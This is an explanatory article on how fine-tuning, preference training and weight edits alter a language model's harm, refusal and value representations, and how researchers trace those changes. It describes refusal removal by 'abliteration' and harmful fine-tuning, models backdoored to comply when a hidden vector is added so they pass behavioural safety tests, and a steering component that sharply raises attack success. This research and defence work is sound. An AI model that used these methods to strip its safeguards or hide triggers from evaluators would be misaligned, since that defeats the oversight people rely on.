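# How changes to a language model's weights alter its value-related representations, and how to trace them

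## What is compared when a model's weights change

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Developers usually continue to adjust these weights after the model can write, training it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Companies then adapt it to their own work. If the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, and some people do so to remove its refusals. Any of these changes can alter what the model refuses, endorses or prioritises.

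To find out how a change in weights affected a model's internals, researchers compare the original model with the changed model. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, calls the search for differences between two models' internals "model diffing".

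### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every later component adds its output. The components sit in layers, often a few dozen of them. Within a layer, attention heads first bring in information from earlier positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position on its own. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

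h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights. Since components only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus all the outputs so far. A researcher can therefore split this sum to measure how much each head or MLP contributed.

An attention head computes three smaller vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. ("Value" here is a technical term unrelated to ethics.) The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors and adds the result to the stream. Separate weight matrices determine which positions a head draws on and what it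 copies from them, so a change to the model's weights can alter one without altering the other.

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each has an output vector, which is part of the weights, and adds that vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds to the stream's current contents.

After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The first few tokens of an answer matter a great deal for refusals, because an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" rarely goes on to give instructions. A common measure is therefore the refusal margin, which is the score of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token at the start of the answer.

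Some concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors. Researchers usually find such a direction by taking a difference in means. To find one for harmfulness, they run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the vectors over each group, and subtract one average from the other. Projecting the vectors from a new prompt onto this direction then gives a score for harmfulness.

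### Ways of changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of weight change. A developer collects prompts with the answers the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y after prompt x. The examples can shift a model's values even when they aren't about values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models questions on contested topics at intervals during fine-tuning, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as support, neutral or oppose. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. Training the same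 model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions, changed the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15. Even harmless examples can weaken refusals, and training on a narrow subject sometimes causes misbehaviour far outside that subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. It freezes the original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the changed model uses W + (α/r)BA. B has r columns, A has r rows, α is a fixed scaling factor, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA adjusts 131,072. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA gives weight matrices "intruder dimensions", strong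 new axes that resemble none of the original matrix's axes. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them among the strongest axes, even where both methods reached the same accuracy on the task. A finding about a LoRA-trained model therefore needs to be checked again before it is applied to a fully fine-tuned one.

Preference training works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on such pairs and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Write g(y) = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) for the amount by which the changed model π has raised the log-probability of an answer over the original model π₀. DPO minimises

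−log σ(β(g(y⁺) − g(y⁻))),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that controls how closely the changed model stays to the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains more than the rejected one.

DPO changes individual weights very little. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that after DPO against toxic language, every parameter of GPT-2 kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier state, and the MLP vectors that promote toxic words remained. The paper attributed the drop in toxicity to DPO damping the few neurons that use those vectors. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation in four models by setting only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This produced between 2.5% and 24%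 of the full drop in toxicity. Much of the rest came from shifts spread across the other MLP neurons, so looking for a single altered part would have missed most of the effect.

Whether preference training changes a model's values depends on how much the preferred and rejected answers differ in the values they express. Bhatia and colleagues found that it rarely changed the stances set by fine-tuning, because the two answers in each pair express nearly the same values in standard datasets. The stances changed when they trained on a dataset built to contrast the values in each pair.

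A direct edit changes chosen weight matrices by calculation, without a general training run. A rank-one edit replaces W with W + uvᵀ, so an input x yields Wx + u(v·x), which is the old output plus the vector u scaled by how well x matches v. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used such edits, in a method called ROME, to rewrite single facts. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applied the method to moral judgements. One of its roughly 1,200 test edits changes what "cheating on an exam" illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity".

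Rank-one edits can also target a whole disposition. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction from 50 pairs of requests and added a rank-one term along it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Yi-6B-Chat then refused 99.5% of harmful requests, up from 81.3%, while its compliance with harmless ones fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. The opposite edit projects the direction out of the same matrices, producing an "abliterated" model that hardly refuses anything.

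### What counts as value-related

A value-related representation is a pattern of activity inside a model that tracks or drives recognition of harm, refusal, honesty, character traits such as a tendency to flatter, or the priority given to a value. Many studies of value priorities draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes people by how they rank values such as security, achievement and benevolence.

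Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harm recognition from refusal in three chat models, though researchers had long treated them as one thing. They compared internal activations at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the prompt was harmful. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the models failed to refuse still clustered with other harmful requests at the earlier position.

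None of this shows that a model holds a value. A network that predicts text well has to represent cruelty to continue a story about a cruel man, and it may represent benevolence for the same reason. Barez and colleagues draw a narrower, practical distinction between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can read out information that later layers never use. Showing that a representation can be decoded is therefore weaker than showing that the model uses it. Showing use is still weaker than showing that the model holds a value, which would require at least that the representation guide choices across many different situations. Bhatia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a model's value on a topic as its average stance over many questions. That definition is workable, but it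 covers only the model's outputs and not what produced them.

### Why behaviour is not enough

One reason to look beyond a model's outputs is that testing them covers only the current weights, which someone may later change. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply when someone adds one small, fixed vector at a middle layer. The modified models refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and a probe that separates refusals from compliant answers gave both versions nearly identical scores. The team then fine-tuned both versions on harmful data. The modified models reached 80% compliance by step 5, the earliest checkpoint, while the originals took 10, about 17 and 25 steps on average.

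The team trained the doctored models to be weak to that one vector, so its effect is unsurprising. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence because the doctored models also failed first on harmful data from a source not used to build them. Still, it shows only that such a weakness can exist. The same tests on four released, safety-trained models found no large gap, though Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16 of 60 requests under a small push along the harmful direction, compared with 8 under a random push.

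The same kind of split appears without any planted vector. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) followed a behaviour that the final round of training did not target. It compared two versions of a model, only one of which had gone through an earlier "formation" stage of fine-tuning. At first, neither version showed the behaviour in any of its answers. After identical further training, the version with the formation stage showed it in 25% to 93% of answers, while the other still showed it in none.

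Whether an edit can restore a model's refusals also depends on the model's internal representations. Dolphin's makers fine-tuned this series of models to ignore safety rules. Abu Shairah and colleagues restored refusals in these models with their rank-one edit, which amplified what remained of the models' own safety direction. The edit would have nothing to amplify in a model that had lost this direction, but a test with harmful requests could miss the difference because both models might comply.

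A model's internal representations can change substantially while its refusal rate barely changes. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) measured the geometry of internal activity during low-rank fine-tuning and found substantial reorganisation in TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral, whose refusal rates stayed at about 2–3%. The shift in next-token probabilities, a finer measure of output, did reflect some of the change. The mismatch is therefore partly due to the coarseness of refusal rates rather than to a limit of behavioural testing in general.

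### Four possible fates

When a model's weights change, most effects on a representation fall into four types, which can all be illustrated with one hypothetical model. The original model refuses to explain how to get into a neighbour's locked flat, and a researcher has found a direction in its residual stream that separates such requests from harmless ones.

Suppose that, after fine-tuning on burglars' forum posts, the changed model's internal activity no longer distinguishes the flat request from a request for a bread recipe. The representation is *lost*, meaning that nobody can decode it. Re-extraction, which is computing the direction again in the changed model, finds a working direction if the representation has only moved, but not if it is lost. A conclusion that the representation is lost remains provisional because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a weak probe can miss information that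 is there.

*Moved* means that the information now lies along another direction. After training on legal documents, for example, the invented model still separates the flat request from the recipe, but a researcher who measures along the old direction sees no difference. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found such rotation in real models. Harmful fine-tuning rotated their harmfulness directions by 54.4 degrees on average, and the probability that an answer opens with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 across five models to 0.03–0.07. The angle alone does not show whether the new direction functions as the old one did. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) approaches this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activity while it runs. If the changed model responds to a newly extracted vector but not to the old one, the direction has rotated. If it responds to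 neither, steering along a single direction has stopped working.

A representation can also survive intact but be *overridden*. In this case, the invented model marks the flat request as harmful exactly as before, but fine-tuning on eager customer-service replies has raised the score of "Certainly" so much that the answer starts with it anyway. Decoding distinguishes an overridden representation from a lost one because the overridden signal is still present, and patching activity between the two models can then locate what outweighs it. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal recognition of harm.

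In the last case, the representation is *replaced*, and the behaviour may not change. The invented model still refuses, but a handful of attention heads that respond to the word "neighbour" now produce the refusal, and the old direction contributes nothing. Directional ablation, which removes the part of the activity that lies along a direction, reveals the replacement if removing the old direction stops refusals in the original model but not in the changed one. Barez and colleagues report that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore considers separately how closely the new refusal direction resembles the old one and whether refusal still depends on the new one.

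Real cases are usually mixed. A direction can rotate and weaken at the same time, and a model may still recognize harm after fine-tuning that severely damages refusal.

### Observing and intervening

Some of these methods only observe. Decoding does, whether by a probe or by projection onto a direction, and so do attention maps, which display a head's attention pattern. Others intervene: they alter the activity in mid-run and measure what happens to the output. If h is the residual stream and v a direction of length one, the three main interventions are:

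- steering, which replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the dose;
- directional ablation, which replaces h with h − (h·v)v;
- activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. In cross-model patching both runs use the same prompt, but one uses the original model and the other the changed model.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), probes take little computation but don't guarantee that a finding is causal, while patching is the standard for causal claims but takes far more computation.

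Jiang and colleagues' doctored models show what the extra work can reveal. The team copied the middle-layer activity of each doctored model into its original, leaving the original's weights unchanged. The originals then complied with 17% (Gemma), 55% (Llama) and 43% (Qwen) of harmful requests, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when the team patched in the originals' own activity. The probe had missed the difference partly because it used activity averaged over the answer, whereas the difference appeared at the last token of the prompt. Projecting the activity at that token did reveal it, but only along a direction that the team had obtained by first training an openly harmful version of each model.

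Interventions can also be misleading. If ablating a representation doesn't change the model's behaviour, the information may still matter, because the model may have a redundant copy elsewhere. If steering works, the direction has some influence on the output, but Barez and colleagues point out that steering may act through pathways the model doesn't normally use. A large enough perturbation in any direction may also break a model, so Jiang and colleagues compared their optimised attacks with random perturbations of the same size. The attacks produced harmful answers from the doctored models on 54% to 86% of prompts, compared with at most 12% for the random perturbations.

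## Measuring a value direction before and after the change

Researchers comparing two models usually start with observation because it takes less work than intervention. They find a direction for harmfulness, refusal or benevolence in the original model, measure activity along it, and repeat the measurement in the changed model. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to choose what to contrast and to decide whether the second measurement should use the old direction or a new one.

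### Extracting a direction

The researcher first needs two sets of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, because subtraction keeps every difference between them. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* when they looked for directions for the ten values in Schwartz's theory. They asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express each value. For "security", many of the positive texts were about online accounts and money. The positive and negative sets shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent words, so a classifier could do well by detecting digital topics.

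The team then used GPT-4o to rewrite each positive text as a negative one, keeping the scene and sentence structure but reversing the value behind the characters' actions. The two sets now shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and about 100 pairs per value were enough. Some of the old bias may have survived, since the word that the new security direction favoured most in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was "Installing".

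Researchers then choose which token positions to measure. They often use the last token of the prompt because attention can gather information from the whole request there. When a concept shows in the model's answer, they often average the activations over all the answer's tokens.

Researchers also have to pick a layer, usually the one where the direction best classifies held-out texts or has the strongest effect in steering. Directions from different layers aren't interchangeable. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) extracted one direction at every layer of Qwen3-8B and found that directions from layers before layer 13 were nearly at right angles to those from later layers. Researchers should therefore measure the changed model at the same layer and position as the original, because switching layers could produce an apparent change.

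The direction can then be computed in two ways. If μ₁ is the average activation on the positive texts and μ₀ the average on the negative ones, the difference in means is

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

A linear probe instead learns a vector w and a number b such that

p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 when the activation h comes from a positive text and close to 0 when it comes from a negative one. The direction is w divided by its length.

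A probe and a difference in means can give different directions because the difference in means ignores how much the activations vary within each class. Suppose the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is the same on two features, but one feature is much noisier. The difference in means weights both features equally, while a probe relies mostly on the less noisy one. If both classes are Gaussian with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the best probe direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Fine-tuning can therefore rotate the probe direction by making one feature noisier, even if neither mean changes. An angle between a probe direction in one model and a difference in means in the other would be hard to interpret.

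### Length, angle and separation

Three quantities describe what happened to a direction. Its length,

‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²),

is the distance between the two class averages. It needs to be judged against the typical size of activations at that layer, since fine-tuning may enlarge them all. The cosine similarity between the old direction v and the new one v′,

cos θ = (v·v′) / (‖v‖ ‖v′‖),

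is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To measure class separation, a researcher projects every activation onto the direction and computes

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the two classes and s is the standard deviation within a class. Many papers report the AUC instead, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

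Imagine a model whose residual stream has only two dimensions. Harmless prompts scatter around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The difference in means is (4, 0), and a threshold halfway along it, at 2, classifies 97.7% of prompts correctly.

Fine-tuning now moves the harmful average to (2.4, 3.2). The new difference still has length √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4, but its cosine with the old one is (4 × 2.4) / (4 × 4) = 0.6, a rotation of 53 degrees. Harmful prompts average 2.4 along the old direction, so about a third of them fall below the threshold, and overall accuracy drops to 81.6%. A new probe trained on the changed model is right 97.7% of the time, as before.

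Reusing the old direction without retraining the probe would make harm recognition look weaker, while retraining alone would miss the rotation. Part of the apparent loss comes from keeping the old threshold. Moving it to 1.2 raises accuracy along the old direction to 88.5%, and the AUC along that direction is still 0.955, so the old direction can remain fairly informative even after a large rotation.

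Other changes leave different traces:

| Change | Harmless average | Harmful average | Cosine with old direction | Length | d on old direction | d on new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rotated | (0, 0) | (2.4, 3.2) | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Weakened | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both classes shifted | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
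| Lost | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The cosine can thus be 1 even after a severe weakening. When both classes shift together, the average score of harmful prompts halves even though they are as easy to tell from harmless ones as before, so measuring only harmful prompts is risky.

### Reusing the old direction or extracting a new one

We can compare directions across the two models only because the changed model started from the original's weights and so uses the same coordinates. Two models trained separately from scratch have no common axes, so the cosine between their directions would be meaningless.

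Reusing the old direction tests whether the changed model still produces the signal that the original model's later layers received. If fine-tuning left those layers mostly unchanged, they may still respond to the old direction, and information that has rotated away from it may no longer trigger a refusal. But a weaker signal along the old direction doesn't show whether the representation moved or was lost.

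Re-extraction can distinguish a lost representation from a rotated one, provided the researcher tests the new direction on fresh prompts. Even if the representation is lost, re-extraction returns a direction, because noise makes the means of two finite samples differ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this noise vector is almost exactly at right angles to the old direction, so the loss would look like a 90-degree rotation.

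Neither measurement alone can identify an overridden or a replaced representation, because the old direction may still separate the classes perfectly in both cases. The researcher also needs the model's answers to identify an overridden representation and an intervention to identify a replaced one.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Safety training makes harmful requests and refused requests nearly the same set, so a direction that contrasts refused harmful prompts with accepted harmless ones could represent either property. Zhao and colleagues separated them with the mismatched cases, namely harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They gave each activation h the score

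s(h) = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(accepted harmless)),

which is positive if h is closer to the typical refused harmful request. On this score the refused harmless requests showed the same split as the accepted harmful ones: they sorted by harm at the last token of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the whole input, though in Llama 2 the refusal pattern appeared only in the later layers.

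The markers between these two positions seem to help produce the refusal. When the team left them out, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3.

A steering experiment gave causal evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. The team appended a question to harmless requests, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to an affirmative such as "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The refusal direction may do little more than favour answers that open with a negative, but even then it differs from a direction that changes the answer about harm.

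Harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. A single average direction could therefore hide a change confined to one category, such as fraud, so a careful comparison would use a separate direction for each category.

### How far fine-tuning moves them

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* used both re-extraction and angles. The team fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, then trained separate probes on the original and fine-tuned versions to distinguish harmful from harmless cybersecurity requests. All three fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests on a standard test, but the probes' AUC stayed above 0.97 in the later layers, so the information was not lost. Because the team trained each probe afresh, the result doesn't show that the original safety mechanism survived, as the paper notes.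 The high AUC may also partly reflect wording, since almost any language model can distinguish a request for malware from an ordinary one.

The direction rotated by an average of 54.4 degrees across five models, which suggests that the representation moved. The rotation reached 72 degrees in Llama-3.2-3B and 69 in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is the dominant signal. If the team also measured the angles there, some of the rotation may have occurred because refusal disappeared, not because the models changed how they represent harm.

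The same team built a defence called SafeHold, which adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss, both using eight fixed harmful prompts. One term keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer close to the original's, and the other trains it to produce a complete refusal. SafeHold reduced the average attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning from 95.1% to 23.1%. The average rotation with SafeHold was 20.4 degrees.

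SafeHold's loss has no term for angles, so constraining the output was enough to keep the direction closer to its old position. The team computed each direction from only 48 harmful and 48 harmless requests, but the same procedure gave 20.4 degrees in the defended models, so sampling error can hardly explain most of the 54.4 degrees. It remains unclear whether the rotation caused the harmful answers, since SafeHold also changed much else, and the amount of rotation did not predict safety in ablation experiments described later.

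The team's evidence from single neurons is weaker. They selected MLP neurons whose activity marked harmful requests in the original models and found that 44% to 55% of them were less active after harmful fine-tuning. About half would be less active if the changes had no consistent direction.

A measurement at the end of the prompt also covers only the start of the answer. After the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code, the model still had a probability above 0.9 of opening its answer with a refusal on 32 test requests. In 22 of those cases, it went on to produce harmful content.

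Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, treated refusal as a small set of directions instead of one. They extracted a "refusal cone" from the original model, which consists of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. Let the columns of B₀ be these directions, each of length one. The part of an activation h that lies in their span is Ph, with P = B₀B₀ᵀ. The paper's alignment score is the cosine between h and Ph, which simplifies to

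alignment = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖,

the length of that part relative to the whole. This score reuses the old geometry. For the comparison with a re-extracted cone, whose directions form the matrix Bₜ, they computed

drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖∗,

where k is the number of directions and ‖·‖∗ adds up the matrix's singular values. The drift is one minus the average cosine of the angles between the two subspaces.

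They followed both scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during training on just ten harmful examples:

| Checkpoint | Alignment with old cone | Drift of re-extracted cone | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

A drift of 0.31 means an average cosine of 0.69, or a rotation of about 46 degrees if all the directions turned equally. That is in the same range as the rotations in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. The model's activity on harmful prompts also became more concentrated within the cone. The strongest of the four directions accounted for 31% of that activity before training and 53% afterwards, a change that a single cosine would not show.

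Any two quantities that change steadily during training will track each other, so the close match between alignment and attack success is weaker evidence of a link than it seems. Asif and Amiri also measured alignment on harmful prompts, so a shift common to all prompts could have lowered the alignment. The final row is identical to their result for representation fine-tuning, which freezes the weights and trains small edits to the residual stream. The figures therefore probably describe that method, although the paper reports the same trends for LoRA.

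Asif and Amiri's defence, RefusalGuard, provides better evidence. It penalises any movement that training causes inside the old refusal subspace. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.5, final alignment rose from 0.63 to 0.89 and attack success fell from 0.41 to 0.07, while a score for ordinary usefulness fell from 0.781 to 0.749. Since they set the penalty themselves, a shared trend over time can't explain this relationship. The penalty may still work partly by slowing the learning of harmful examples in general. Penalising movement in another subspace that carries as much of the activity would test that.

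### Directions for Schwartz's values

A priority for tradition or achievement is harder to detect in a model's output than refusal, because it shows only in how the model weighs one consideration against another. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected answers to about 26,000 real user queries and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer expressed a given Schwartz value. They took the difference in mean activations between answers that did and didn't express the value as its "intrinsic" direction. They then repeated the procedure with a system prompt telling the model to prioritise the value, to get a "prompted" direction.

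The two directions for the same value overlapped but weren't the same. To find out what each contributed on its own, the team removed from each vector its component along the other:

v(intrinsic only) = v(intrinsic) − [(v(intrinsic)·v(prompted)) / ‖v(prompted)‖²] v(prompted).

They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the full and the reduced vectors and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. Averaged over ten values and five languages, the full intrinsic vectors raised the target value's score by 1.74 points, and the full prompted vectors raised it by 2.21. After the subtraction, the intrinsic vectors raised it by only 0.47 points, while the prompted vectors still raised it by 1.62.

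Much of what remained in the prompted vectors had little to do with any particular value. The differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in similar directions for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. When the team added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along with system prompts that encouraged compliance, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. The common component seems to promote obedience to instructions.

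If a researcher extracts a "benevolence" direction with value-setting prompts before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning makes the model less likely to follow instructions, the direction may shrink even though the model's tendency towards benevolence hasn't changed. Intrinsic vectors reduce this risk, but they require many labelled answers and depend on the labelling model's criteria for each value.

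Researchers can also examine the ten directions as a group. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism next to each other and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. Han and colleagues took the component shared by each value's intrinsic and prompted vectors and reduced the ten components to two dimensions, which kept 72.5% of their variance. The values fell into groups that roughly matched Schwartz's four broader domains. The differences between the intrinsic and prompted vectors showed no such arrangement.

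Some changes alter every value direction but preserve the relations between them. If fine-tuning applied the same rotation to ten value directions, each would have a lower cosine with its old version, but the cosines among the ten would stay the same. Comparing the cosines between every pair of directions before and after training would show whether the values had changed relative to one another.

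### Predicting the effect of training on one value

Such grids are useful in practice if they show which values will change together. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. For the 49 values with enough preference data, they trained four models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families on one value at a time, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning.

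They then scored each trained model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values favour different actions. If a is the score for some value before training and a′ the score afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) for a rise, and (a′ − a) / a for a fall.

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as 0.5 because it closes half the remaining gap to 1. This gave a 49-by-66 table of effects for every model and training method.

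Before the training on single values, the team extracted a vector for each value. One method took the difference in average activations between answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it. The result is called a persona vector, and other researchers have used such vectors to track character traits through fine-tuning. The team used the cosine between two values' vectors to predict how much training on one would affect the other. Predictions from the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. The correlation was only 0.05 when the predictions came from comparing written descriptions of the values using a sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors by meaning.

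Much of that gap came from representing a value by behaviour instead of by its definition, so access to the model's internals explains only part of it. When the team applied the same embedding model to example answers instead of descriptions, the correlation rose substantially, though it stayed below that of the activation methods.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful for choosing which side effects to test first, but it is too weak to replace the tests. A cosine could not have predicted side effects perfectly, because it is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated that this asymmetry limits any symmetric measure to a correlation of about 0.89.

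They also computed a grid of cosines between persona vectors for each of eight combinations of model and training method. The average correlation between the grids was 0.84, so different models organise these values similarly even though their individual directions can't be compared. The experiment doesn't show how the vectors move during training, because the predictions used vectors extracted before training.

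### The "value axis" is about expected success

*The Value Axis* uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of the reward one can expect from a situation, not in the ethical sense. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed.

The team built the axis from 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first rewrite after the assistant had worked out the rule and found the point where it satisfies the rule. The axis is the average activation after that point minus the average before it. At layers 21 and 22, it distinguished text before that point from text after it with an AUC above 0.95, even for rules the team hadn't used to build it. Activity along the axis was higher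 when the model judged its own answer to a mathematics problem correct, and it dropped just before the model changed its approach. Steering the model towards high values on the axis made it change its approach less often.

The team then tested whether preference training alters this signal. They used DPO to train 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one arbitrary word from a list, which raised the average rate of choosing the preferred word from 27% to 88%. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. That rate rose in 44 of the 50 models, although the training objective did not include confidence or success. The axis captures only part of what DPO changed, because the models chose the preferred word far more often than it scored highest on the axis.

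The effect depended on where the word appeared. In ten of the models, the preferred word went from ranking first 24.1% of the time to 35.9% when it appeared in the assistant's answer, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it appeared in the user's prompt. This fits the interpretation that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course rather than the appeal of the word itself. The confidence also affected unrelated work. When the team asked 20 of the models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments.

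The paper does not describe re-extracting the axis after DPO. If DPO also rotated the axis, the measured rise could be smaller or larger than the real change in confidence.

After Qwen3-8B's general post-training, politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?" scored low on the axis, which they did not in the base model. The other experiments suggest that these scores reflect low confidence that an answer will turn out well, though they could be misread as moral disapproval of the topic.

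## Finding value changes without choosing a concept first

Even the 66 value vectors that Liu and colleagues extracted can only show changes in those 66 values. If training made a model unusually cautious about copyright, a researcher who measured only harmfulness and benevolence would miss the change. Several methods therefore start with the difference in activations between the original and modified models, and researchers name the concept afterwards.

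### Average differences on unrelated text

The simplest of these methods subtracts one model's activations from the other's on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models. At a middle layer, they computed

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

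for each of the first five token positions j, where h comes from the original model and h′ from the changed one.

They then decoded δ into tokens with the logit lens and Patchscope. The logit lens multiplies δ by the model's final matrix, as if δ were the last layer's output. Patchscope, which worked better, inserts a scaled copy of δ into a prompt of repeated tokens, so the model tends to continue with a token that names what δ represents. They also steered the changed model with δ while it answered 20 everyday requests.

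They tried this on 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad advice, and six had been trained to keep a word secret. The remaining one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For the cat model, the decoded tokens included "cat" and "kitty". When they steered it with δ and requested a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response mentioned "cozy cat coffee". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the group of models.

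People can read too much into a list of tokens, so the team gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general topic, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
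| Decoded differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Decoded differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary sample answers, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the topic of training more easily than the change in behaviour. From the differences alone, it reliably noticed bad training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six bad-advice models.
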